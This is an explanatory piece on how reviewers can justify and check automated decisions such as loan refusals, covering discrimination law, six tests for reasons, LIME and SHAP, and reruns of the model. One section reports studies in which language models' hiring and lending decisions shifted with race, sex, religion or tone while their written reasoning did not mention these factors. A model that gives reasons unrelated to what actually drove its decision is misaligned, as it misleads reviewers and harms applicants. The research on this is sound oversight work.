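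The model's reasons can still matter when a human makes the final decision, because the human may not see every case. If people review only refusals, the model's output determines which files reach them. A banker who sincerely believes in refusing everyone with a score below 720 could apply that rule to every file she receives, while the model approves White applicants with scores of 680 whose files she never sees.

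The reviewer therefore needs both the justification for a decision and a true account of what caused it. A reason that would justify the decision should count in its favour only if the system actually relied on it, or if the reviewer has decided the case afresh and can show that others in the same position get the same treatment.

### Reasons that disadvantage a group

A bad motive can make an otherwise good reason unacceptable, but a reason can also be unacceptable when nobody meant any harm. European law calls it indirect discrimination when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, even if no one intended it. The organisation can defend the rule only by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim, that it is a suitable means of achieving that aim, and that no less harmful means would work.

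The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test to a neighbourhood in *CHEZ* (case C-83/14, 2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering, while meters in other districts were at about 1.7 metres. The Court accepted that preventing tampering was a legitimate aim and that high meters might serve it. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company could have protected its network in a less humiliating way, and whether the benefit was worth the burden on residents who could no longer read their own meters. The Court also said that if the company had adopted the practice for reasons relating to ethnic origin, it would be direct discrimination, which is subject to a different test and is much harder to defend.

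A lender that uses postcodes faces the same questions. Reducing defaults is a legitimate aim, and a postcode may help to predict them. The difficult question is whether the lender could predict defaults nearly as well from an applicant's own payment history, which would not count the neighbours' defaults against the applicant.

The American counterpart is disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer in that case required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that needed neither. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. A worker must identify a practice that disadvantages a protected group more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer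 refused to adopt.

Disparate impact is in a weaker position in 2026 than it was two years earlier. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop prioritizing its enforcement. The order could not repeal the employment statute, so workers can still sue under it. Credit law offers less protection, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention effects and the doctrine has rested largely on Regulation B and its commentary. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from the regulation. States can still act under their own laws, however, as Massachusetts did in its 2025 settlement with Earnest. A lender that operates in several countries or states would be unwise to drop the test from its standard because one federal agency no longer supports it.

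### Reasons and the people who receive them

Discrimination law settles whether some reasons are allowed, but two permitted reasons can still conflict. Some theorists look for the answer in a legal or ethical norm from outside the system. Tajouri and colleagues report that Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer hold that justifying a result means judging it against such a norm. A lender might say that it refused a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of income, the limit its credit policy sets to keep borrowers from taking on more than they can repay. The applicant can dispute the figure, or argue that a new permanent job should change it. Henin and Le Métayer connect justification to contestability in this way because a person needs a norm against which to challenge a result.

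Tajouri and colleagues do not think that an external norm is always necessary, or that it is enough. They derive four kinds of justification by combining the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of rational discussion with the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman's view that an argument succeeds by winning the agreement of the people it addresses. Technical justifications appeal to scientific standards, norm-oriented ones to legal or moral rules, and expressive ones to values that the recipient shares. Communicative justifications emerge from an exchange of arguments in which the recipient can respond.

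They test this scheme on Parcoursup, the French university admissions platform. Its predecessor sometimes drew lots between equally good candidates, and in 2017 France's highest administrative court found no legal basis for the practice. The ministry defends Parcoursup as a better matching algorithm and as compliant with the 2018 law that introduced it. Neither defence satisfies rejected applicants, because most of them dispute neither the mathematics nor the law. They believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice, and nobody has explained to them why other considerations should override that belief.

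Applicants to master's courses can be given a reason that is closer to a pretext. According to research that Tajouri and colleagues cite, the rules forbid universities to select master's students by grades, but the director of one law programme said that it did so in practice. The admissions platform recorded rejected candidates as having a "satisfactory level" and admitted ones as "excellent". One rejected candidate wanted to become a notary and had done internships in the profession, but she could not tell from such a label whether anyone had considered them.

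The recipient's agreement can't be the test of a justification. A disappointed applicant may reject an excellent reason or accept a poor one that is kindly worded. Tajouri and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring reasons that people could endorse after proper deliberation. For a reviewer, this means the applicant must have a real chance to reply.

Under another approach, a reason must be one that everyone could accept, whether or not they actually do. This idea, known as public reason, comes from political philosophers including Habermas and John Rawls, who held that people with power over others should defend its use with reasons that citizens of different religions and moral outlooks could share. Reuben Binns applied it to algorithms in a 2018 article, arguing that an organisation must justify its algorithmic decisions by values that nobody could reasonably reject. A lender could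 not, for example, defend refusing a loan by citing a religious teaching about debt.

The political theorist Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects that such a standard puts justification above political dispute and leaves citizens to receive it passively. No reason will satisfy every actual citizen, so philosophers who use this approach tend to ask what imagined people with better information and motives would accept. Pamuk prefers a practice in which officials defend their choices in public, their critics answer, and voters or institutions can impose consequences. For someone reviewing a loan, public reason is also limited because it can exclude bad reasons but can't determine whether the cut-off should be 660 or 720, since reasonable people could accept either.

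### Six tests for a reason

People's objections to decisions are a good starting point for a standard, because each one corresponds to something a reviewer should have checked. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) lists objections that a decision is unfair, that it rests on a factual error, that the organisation applied the wrong rule or misapplied the right one, and that someone with the same characteristics got a different answer. Sorting these objections and adding the arguments about weight and about replying gives six tests.

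| Test | What the reviewer asks | An objection that would succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted ground | May the organisation count this against anyone? | "You refused me because of my religion." |
| Correct facts | Is the information true and properly classified? | "You listed my children as dependants, but they are adults." |
| Relevance to the purpose | Does this bear on what the decision is for? | "What my treatment cost does not show how ill I am." |
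| Enough weight | Do the reasons that passed the other tests support the result by themselves? | "One late payment six years ago can't outweigh everything since." |
| Like cases treated alike | Do other people with the same relevant facts get the same result? | "You lent to someone with my score and my income." |
| An answer the person could contest | Could the person tell what evidence would defeat this reason? | "You told me my level was 'satisfactory'. What am I supposed to reply?" |

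The permitted-ground test comes first because predictive power can't make up for failing it. Babic and colleagues describe the commitment that race, ethnicity and religion should never affect a patient's place in an organ queue, whatever the consequences. Whether other grounds are permitted depends on how the organisation uses them. Dignum and colleagues point out that "we took your age into account" may explain a refusal without justifying it, whereas a lender might defend a rule that borrowers must be legally adult and must finish repaying before they retire. An input that disadvantages a protected group more than others must also pass the indirect-discrimination test. A reviewer can't search for less harmful alternatives while reviewing a single case, so the organisation should do this in advance for every input and tell reviewers which inputs passed.

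Checking facts is easier, but reviewers should do more than check that a number matches a document. In the example of the children, the lender may have their names and ages right and still be wrong to treat them as dependants. Dignum and colleagues treat arguments from direct evidence, such as an identity card showing someone's age, as generally the strongest in a dispute, though the system may have misread even such evidence.

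Relevance is a difficult standard because models find patterns that nobody can interpret. Pamuk mentions that a child-protection system might rate a child as high risk because of the parent's postcode or shopping habits. That explanation could accurately describe how the system works and still make no sense as a reason to investigate a family. Some legal scholars answer that officials need not show any intuitive connection between an input and a decision. Whoever writes the standard must choose between accepting any input that improves predictions and requiring a connection that someone can put into words. The stricter rule seems better for decisions about individuals, since an applicant can't contest a correlation, but a lender that adopts it may have to give up some accuracy.

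No standard can specify in advance exactly how much every reason should weigh. If it could, the organisation would hardly need a model. Babic and colleagues point out that a law school might agree that only university grades and an entrance test should count in admissions, and still use a model to find the best way to combine them. The weight test therefore requires only that the reviewer set aside every reason that has failed another test and consider whether the remaining ones would still lead to the same result under the organisation's own rules.

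Comparison with other cases is the only one of the six tests that would have exposed the bank with two cut-offs. It requires access to approvals as well as refusals, and agreement about which differences are relevant. It also applies to decisions made at different times. In the flu example, Babic and colleagues imagine that the hospital notices the racial imbalance and suddenly starts treating the poorest patients first. The totals may then look balanced, but the hospital has applied different rules to earlier and later patients, and it owes people an explanation for the change.

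The contestability test applies to the answer the person receives, which can pass without persuading them. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, recommend that justifications state the values behind a decision, include arguments on both sides, invite challenge and suit the relationship between the organisation and the person. They illustrate this with a system that was to rate the employability of Austrian jobseekers until the authorities halted it in 2020. Their sample answer to whether a wrong rating could harm someone gives the case for and against instead of a reassurance. A lender's answer could be much shorter. "We refused you because of two defaults in the past three years" passes because the applicant could prove that one of the defaults was somebody else's, whereas "You did not meet our lending criteria" fails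 because it gives the applicant nothing specific to dispute.

The reviewer can apply the tests in any order, but a reason must pass all of them. Passing them does not show that the system used the reason, so the reviewer must establish that separately.

### Who writes the standard, and what happens when people disagree

The law mostly leaves the standard to the organisation that makes the decisions, and the organisation has good reasons not to delegate it further. Developers know best what the model predicts, but choosing between caution and access to credit is not a technical decision. Individual reviewers would each write a different standard. Babic and colleagues also oppose leaving the job to software, because data about what people do or prefer cannot determine which moral principle an organisation should adopt. The people affected should not bear the burden either. Kolářová and Schmude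 argue that institutions must check the legitimacy of their own decisions, and they compare shifting this work to the people affected with cookie banners, which gave people formal control over their data but led many to click without reading.

Lawyers should help to write the standard, but a standard that merely restates the law would be too weak. Pamuk draws this lesson from the algorithm that Ofqual used to predict A-level grades in 2020. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. On her account, the algorithm broke no law. The education secretary had authorised it, it followed fixed rules, and it did not discriminate by age, race, sex or religion. The public judged it unfair all the same, because it favoured private schools, and the head of Ofqual resigned. A reviewer armed only with the statutes would have passed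 it. (Pamuk's argument concerns governments, which answer to voters. A private lender does not, though it does answer to regulators and customers.)

Consulting the people whom a system affects can reveal such objections earlier. Kolářová and Schmude cite a 2019 project in which community members helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food and chose how much weight to give factors such as travel time and income. Taking part made them more willing to accept decisions that sent the food elsewhere. But people can accept an unfair rule that they helped write, so their acceptance doesn't show that the rule is fair. A sensible lender would still ask borrowers, credit staff and lawyers to comment on a draft, and would have a named senior manager approve it so that someone is accountable for the result.

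Reasonable people will still disagree. Babic and colleagues decline to say whether a fair procedure or a fair distribution matters more, because they expect the answer to vary. They suggest that a lottery might be a justifiable way to share out scarce vaccines in an emergency but the wrong way to allocate organs in ordinary circumstances. An organisation can't leave the question open, because it has to decide today's applications. It can pick one of the acceptable rules, publish it with the arguments for and against, and apply it to everyone until it openly changes the rule. The bank could use either 660 or 720 as its cut-off, provided that it uses the same one for everybody.

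Reviewers also need to know which disagreements they should settle themselves. If two reviewers disagree about whether an applicant has defaulted, more evidence should resolve it. If they agree on the facts but disagree about whether old defaults should count, the standard is incomplete, and they should send the question back to the people who wrote it. Otherwise the outcome will depend on which reviewer gets the file.

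Some disputes will need to be heard by people outside the organisation. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, and has been unusually open about how the system works. Researchers still disagree about whether it is biased. Its designers reported that it reduced racial disparities, while other researchers concluded that its scores were skewed and that staff had limited the damage by distrusting them. Pamuk thinks the argument has remained among experts because county officials never defended their choices in a public forum that the affected families could reach. Those families could not have learned from more data about the model how many unnecessary investigations the county would accept to find one more child in danger.

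## Testing whether an explanation is true of the system

A reviewer can apply a good standard to the wrong reasons. Suppose the breakdown of the loan refusal attributes 0.12 to the postcode, but the model relied on something else. The reviewer will examine the postcode carefully and miss the real cause. Someone therefore has to check the explanation against the system.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) measures faithfulness by comparing the factors an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. An explanation can fail by naming a factor that made no difference or by omitting one that did. Omissions matter more when a reviewer is looking for bias, because the reviewer has no reason to investigate a factor the explanation doesn't mention.

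### How LIME explains a decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. For the refused applicant, the program would work as follows:

1. Vary the case. The program invents thousands of applicants by altering the real one's details. One has a higher income, another has a different postcode and no defaults.
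2. Query the model. The program runs each invented applicant through the lender's model and records the score.
3. Weight by closeness. Invented applicants who resemble the real one count for more. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real applicant and σ is a width that the user chooses. An invented applicant one width away gets a weight of about 0.37, and one two widths away gets about 0.02.
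4. Fit a simple model. The program looks for a short weighted sum of inputs that reproduces the recorded scores. It squares each error, multiplies it by the closeness weight and makes the total as small as it can. The weights in the resulting sum are the explanation.

Explanations can reveal what a model relies on, which accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, an explanation method, on a model that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism and was right 94% of the time. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

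LIME's last step fits a straight line, which can match a curve near one point but not elsewhere. For example, an invented model divides an applicant's debts by income, squares the result, and refuses the loan if the score is above a cut-off of 0.50. An applicant with a ratio of 0.4 scores 0.16, and near that point the score rises by about 0.08 for each extra 0.1 in the ratio. A line with that slope predicts a score of 0.48 for an applicant with a ratio of 0.8, which is below the cut-off, but the model gives that applicant 0.64 and refuses the loan.

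This is why Babic and colleagues call LIME's results rationalisations. The objection is fair if the lender presents the weights as an account of how its model works. It is weaker if the lender claims only that the weights describe how the model treats applicants close to the one in question. "Each extra 0.1 adds about 0.08" is true for the applicant at 0.4, even though it doesn't hold for the applicant at 0.8.

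LIME's explanation can misdescribe the model even for cases close to the applicant's. LIME approximates the model's scores for those cases with a straight line, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the scores curve sharply there, there may be no line that fits them faithfully. LIME can estimate how well its line fits, and a reviewer should ask for that estimate.

### How SHAP divides a score

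SHAP's method comes from a problem about sharing costs, which Babic and colleagues illustrate with a $20 taxi ride shared by Alice and Bob. If Alice books first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaged over both orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat a model's inputs as the passengers and its score as the fare. The calculation starts from the baseline and then adds the inputs one at a time. An input's attribution is the average change in the score when it joins, over every possible order:

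φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of input i, M is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that have already joined, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the expected score given only those inputs. The sum covers every set that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. If the loan model had only the four inputs in its breakdown, they could join in 24 orders, and the postcode could join after any of eight sets.

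The baseline and the attributions always add up to the model's score, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

For the refused applicant, that is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.60. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of attributions has both this property and two others. The other two are that an absent input gets zero, and that an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

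A breakdown can add up to the correct total and still be wrong. One that gave the defaults 0.25 and the postcode only 0.02 would also add up to 0.60. The proof rules out that breakdown only if the program can work out v(S) exactly, which it usually can't, because most models cannot score an applicant with inputs missing. The program fills the gaps with values from other applicants. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, so the program may combine the applicant's low income with a postcode where nobody on that income lives. Part of the attribution then reflects how the model scores people who don't exist. The choice of other applicants also matters, because comparing the applicant with approved applicants sets a different baseline from comparing them with everybody.

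### When methods disagree

LIME gives slopes and SHAP gives shares of a score, so their numbers should not match exactly. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and all but one accepted this. But they expected different methods to agree on which inputs matter most, in what order and in which direction, and 21 of them had seen methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting towards approval.

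Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each, than on criminal-justice data with seven features. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of the most important regions. In 86% of answers, people choosing between conflicting explanations either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

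Newer studies of credit data still find that explanation methods disagree. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), several versions of SHAP agreed on the ten most important features in German Credit, but LIME shared only six of them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features in another credit-risk model. The order of those eight scored 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, which could be chance with so few features to compare. LIME's top feature, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. These rankings describe a whole model, so they are indirect evidence about any one refusal.

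A lender could run several explanation methods and give the applicant whichever result is hardest to dispute. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites earlier work that raises this concern about legal settings. A lender can reduce the risk by specifying its method and comparison group in the written standard before anyone sees an explanation.

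### Reasons that language models write

A language model does not run LIME or SHAP on itself when it writes out reasons for its decision. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked three models for feature attributions after they had judged whether database records matched, and none of them executed a formal method. Claude described a rule of thumb. ChatGPT-5 claimed to have used formal methods, but there was no way to verify this. Llama-3.1-8B named methods that changed from record to record.

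Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are accurate by changing one fact in a file, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the reasons mention that fact. They usually examine the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models' explanations of hiring decisions. They gave models real résumés with names changed to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. The prompts warned against bias but also included realistic details, such as a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one such setting, Claude Sonnet 4 chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male candidates. Changing the suggested race or sex flipped the decision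 for 63 résumés, and the model's written reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex in any of these cases. With only 63 cases, the true rate of acknowledgment could still be nearly 5%. The researchers also searched three other models' justifications for mentions of race or sex wherever they had found significant bias, and again found none.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, extended the test to seven models and to lending and university admissions. They used a language model to suggest factors that might affect decisions and to write two versions of each application, one with the factor present or strengthened and one with it removed or reversed. They looked for factors that shifted decisions significantly but were mentioned in the models' reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the two versions received different decisions. The loan test used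 2,500 synthetic applications, and the hiring test used 1,336 résumés paired with job descriptions.

| Test | What changed | Shift in decisions | How often the reasoning named it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karvonen and Marks, hiring, Claude Sonnet 4 | Signs of race or sex | 10 to 11 points towards Black and female candidates | 0 of 63 flipped résumés |
| Arcuschin and colleagues, hiring, five of seven models | Signs of sex | 2.8 to 5.1 points towards women | At most 30% of flipped decisions |
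| Arcuschin and colleagues, loans, five of seven models | Signs of sex | 1.5 to 2.8 points towards women | At most 30% of flipped decisions |
| Arcuschin and colleagues, loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Religion | 3.7 points towards minority religions | 12.4% of flipped decisions |

The religion result shows that a model can give a respectable reason for a decision that had a different cause. In one pair of applications with identical finances, a single sentence about religious affiliation changed the decision. The model discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as insurmountable when it refused the loan and as outweighed by good credit when it approved it. A reviewer who saw only the refusal would have found nothing wrong with the reason. Some hidden factors were not protected characteristics. For example, the two Gemma models' approval rates were 3.3 and 4.4 points higher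 for applications in a formal tone, which the models rarely cited.

An explanation can mention a factor without identifying it as a reason for the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan cases Grok's reasoning often dismissed such facts as irrelevant to underwriting, and Arcuschin and colleagues counted dismissals as mentions. A reviewer who searched Grok's output for references to race would find many, some accompanied by a statement that race played no part in the decision.

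The table includes only biases that met the 30% limit, so it does not show the rate across all biases. The models openly cited many other factors that changed their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the rewriting may have altered more than the intended factor, which could affect the apparent direction of a bias. Their automatic check for mentions agreed with human judges 84% of the time. Both groups tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

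*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, argues that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict what the models will do in altered cases. But it also reports a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that someone earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from White to Black and from never married to divorced, the prediction reversed, though the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both findings can be true, since an explanation that names occupation may predict most answers correctly and still fail in the cases where race makes the difference, which are the ones a reviewer checking for bias needs it to predict.

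### Rerunning the model

The most direct check is to change an input that the explanation names and run the model again. In the loan example, a technician finds an applicant from another area with similar income, defaults and employment. The technician copies that applicant's postcode into the refused applicant's file, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the version of the model that made the original decision. The model now returns 0.47, below the 0.50 cutoff, and approves the loan. The test confirms that the postcode raised the score, as the explanation said, and shows that it also changed the outcome. It does not settle whether the refusal should stand.

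The rerun is still needed, even though subtracting the attribution from the score also gives an approval (0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48). The 0.12 is an average over all the orders in which the inputs can join, including those in which the postcode joins before the defaults. Suppose the postcode adds 0.11 without the defaults and 0.13 with them. The defaults come before the postcode in half of the orders, so the attribution is 0.12. But this applicant does have defaults, so switching to a typical postcode lowers the score by 0.13. The attribution also compares the postcode with those of a whole group of applicants, whereas the rerun uses one particular address.

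If a model adds up weighted inputs and those inputs are independent, subtracting an input's attribution from the score gives the same result as rerunning the model with that input set to its average. This is because, as Lundberg and Lee show, each attribution in such a model is the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the average.

For other models, subtraction can give the wrong decision. Suppose a different lender's model scores applicants 0.54 if they have recent defaults, a flagged postcode or both, and 0.30 otherwise. An applicant has both. With people who have neither as the baseline, SHAP splits the extra 0.24 equally, giving each input 0.12. Subtracting the postcode's share leaves 0.42, which looks like an approval. But rerunning the model with an unflagged postcode still gives 0.54 and a refusal, because the defaults alone are enough to produce that score.

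Overlapping grounds like these are common when fixed rules decide. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals by seven rule systems, including those for American food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family had assets above the $100,000 limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to exclude them. The explanation named only the assets. It was true, but if the family had reduced its assets and reapplied, it would have been refused again. Among 17,859 explanations of refusals with several grounds that stated at least one ground in full, 37% would have left the person refused. The most advanced models did far better, with 92% to 99% of their explanations naming enough for some change to reverse the decision. (These models were explaining someone else's rules, so the result says little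 about how well they report their own reasoning.)

An explanation may still be true even if the decision stays the same when the technician changes an input it names. The technician should change the named inputs one at a time and then together. If changing all of them leaves the score where it was, the explanation omits whatever kept it there.

The same problem explains why formal tests of faithfulness can conflict. The sufficiency test keeps only the inputs an explanation names and checks whether the score stays about the same. The comprehensiveness test removes those inputs and checks whether the score falls. For the lender that refuses on either ground, an explanation that names only the defaults does well on sufficiency, because the defaults alone keep the score at 0.54. It does badly on comprehensiveness, because the postcode keeps the score at 0.54 after the defaults are removed. Shanklin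 and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and argue that an auditor must justify the choice of test by what the explanation is for. Removing the postcode is the natural way to find out whether it changed one applicant's result, but that would not reveal that the lender refuses other people for their postcode alone.

### Checking for omissions and unstable explanations

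Changing an input that the explanation does not name can reveal what the explanation leaves out. If the lender's file includes the applicant's college or first name, the technician can change each one and leave the rest of the file alone. The breakdown attributes nothing to them, so if the score moves far from 0.60, the breakdown is incomplete.

Proxies make it harder to test a protected characteristic this way. If the technician changes an applicant's recorded race but keeps the postcode, the new file may describe a combination that rarely occurs, according to *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions. The test could also miss bias, because a model that uses the postcode but not race would return the same score. The study instead compares each applicant with real applicants from the other group who have similar finances. It does not claim that this comparison proves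 what caused a difference.

One rerun is not enough to test an explanation of a language model's decision. The 3.7-point effect of religion in the loan test is roughly 90 extra approvals in 2,500 applications, so a single altered file would probably show no change. The answer can also vary between runs of the same file. The technician should run both versions several times, and on many files if possible, and should use the same method to check the model's own claims about what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds such claims unreliable and recommends testing them in a new conversation, because the original answer could influence the next one.

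Repeating an explanation for the same decision is an easy way to find out how much of it is noise. LIME generates synthetic applicants at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty in its results. Some versions of SHAP also rely on random samples. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeatedly explained a model's income predictions for the same 120 people and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. This may not hold for every model, since *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* rated LIME the most stable of the methods it compared on German Credit, using the paper's own measure of stability.

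Patel also replaced people's exact ages with the midpoint of an age band, a routine step in preparing data. The predicted income class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same while SHAP's number for age changed by more than repetition would normally explain. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, which suggests a reviewer can trust the order of SHAP's items more than their exact sizes, though Patel tested only one model and one dataset. The reviewer can rely on the loan applicant's postcode figure of 0.12 as a lead if ten repeats give values between 0.11 and 0.13, but the figure means very little if the values range from −0.05 to 0.25.

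Comparing LIME with SHAP gives a further check. *XALIGN* (2026), which compared explanation methods on the German Credit data, treats agreement as evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the pattern is correct. Both methods can score unrealistic combinations of inputs, so both can make the same mistake. If they disagree about the postcode, the reviewer should rerun the model with a different postcode to see directly how it responds, rather than choose one explanation or average the two.

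An organisation can also design an explanation to hide a model's use of a forbidden ground, so someone independent of the team that built it should be able to run these checks.

### Using a readable model instead

Most of this work is necessary because the explanation is separate from the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is a leading advocate of avoiding the problem by replacing the black box with a model that people can read. Tajouri and colleagues give a small example for credit:

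Score = 0.5 × recent defaults − 0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history

The lender refuses the loan if the score is above a threshold. A reviewer can recalculate the score by hand, and the calculation involves no sampling. If the lender added a postcode to the formula, anyone who read the formula would see the postcode's weight, whichever applicant's file they had open. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the weight was acceptable.

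Readability also has limits. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can take in a weighted sum if hundreds of inputs contribute significantly to it. Complex data such as text and images are a more serious obstacle. According to Babic and colleagues, one sign that a simple model could match a complex one is that a few underlying quantities capture most of what matters in the data. A loan file with income, debts and payment history may well meet that condition. In a photograph, though, a single pixel means nothing on its own, and in a personal statement, a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

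Post hoc methods can also struggle with images. LIME explains an image's classification by showing which regions mattered, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that highlighting regions cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. The difficulty of building a readable model for images is therefore a weak reason to trust explanations of an unreadable one.

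For an ordinary loan, it seems reasonable to expect the lender to try a readable model first and show how much accuracy it would lose by using one. An employer that screens résumés may have no readable alternative that works, and would then depend on rerunning the system across many files. It could also limit the black box's role by having a language model extract facts such as years of experience and applying a published formula to them. A reviewer could then check each fact against the résumé and recalculate the result. This would work less well for a quality such as "communication skills", where the language model's rating could hide the bias the formula was supposed to expose.

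## Reviewing one decision and comparing it with others

The reviewer now has a written standard and an explanation that a technician has checked against the model, and must decide whether the refusal should stand. A sensible order is to read the file and form a view, check the facts, read the explanation, apply the six tests to each reason, look for what is missing, decide, and record why. Forming a view comes first because nobody can judge a file afresh after seeing the score. Checking the facts comes before reading the explanation because there is no point in studying the explanation of a score based on wrong facts, such as another person's debts.

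### Reading the file before the score

The reviewer first reads the application, payslips, credit record and anything else the applicant has sent in, with the score and recommendation hidden. They then write down a provisional view, such as "two defaults in the past three years, low income, steady job, a close case". This guards against automation bias, since someone who reads "0.60, refuse" first may treat the rest of the file as support for a refusal. The note also lets the reviewer check later whether they changed their mind, and why. A first impression can be biased too, so the reviewer should be ready to abandon it.

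The file should contain more information than the model used. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on making automated decisions open to challenge. They warn that a person at the end of the process may not be a sufficient safeguard if that person lacks the authority to change the result or has only the information the system supplied.

### Checking for wrong inputs

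*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* identifies three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision maker's own standards: wrong inputs, equally good models that give different results for the person, and neglected facts that would change the decision. Wrong inputs are the easiest to establish. An applicant may have changed jobs, a credit history may contain duplicate entries, or a court record may belong to someone with the same name. Applicants often can't spot such errors because they know only the information they entered themselves.

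A lender that relies on its model has to accept what the model returns for the true facts. If the corrected file gets an approval, the lender can defend the refusal only by casting doubt on its own model. Suppose one of the two defaults belonged to someone else with the same name, and the model returned 0.49 for the corrected file. The reviewer would reverse the refusal without having to consider the postcode. An error doesn't justify a reversal by itself if correcting it leaves the score at 0.50 or above, but the reviewer should correct all the errors before rerunning the model, because two small corrections may together bring the score below 0.50.

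In the loan case, the facts are right. Both defaults are the applicant's own, the income matches the payslips, and the address is current.

### Applying the six tests to the loan

The reviewer now reads the explanation and applies the six tests in the lender's standard to each reason that counted against the applicant.

| Test | Recent defaults | Low income | Postcode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted ground | Yes | Yes | Only if the lender can defend it, because it may stand in for ethnic origin |
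| Correct facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance to the purpose | Yes, they show past trouble with repayment | Yes, it limits what the applicant can repay | Doubtful, because it describes the neighbours |
| Enough weight | Not without the postcode | Not without the postcode | Decides the result |
| Like cases treated alike | Yes, the lender counts them against everyone | Yes | No, the model approves the same finances at another address |
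| An answer the person could contest | Yes, with proof of payment | Yes, with payslips | Hardly, because the applicant can't disprove anything about the area |

The defaults and the low income are acceptable reasons, but the refusal also depends on the postcode. Without it, the breakdown adds up to 0.48 and the technician's rerun gave 0.47, both below the cut-off for refusal.

Testing each reason separately prevents a reviewer from accepting a bad one because the others are good. A reviewer who reads the list as a whole sees two recent defaults and a low income, finds the refusal reasonable and may stop checking.

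A strange explanation doesn't prove that a decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* gives an example from the German Credit data, in which a model refused someone who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so the model is probably wrong about somebody in this range. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344. The paper proves that LIME has a similar limit. Even if a reviewer is right about what should count, a conflict with LIME's weights shows only that the model's estimates are off somewhere near the applicant.

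### Whether the lender can defend the postcode

The lender will probably reply that people in the applicant's area default more often. Suppose that 12% of borrowers there default, against 8% elsewhere, but that the rates are 8.5% and 8% among borrowers with similar incomes and payment histories. The model already has nearly all the information that the postcode could add, so raising the score by 0.12 because of the postcode is out of proportion.

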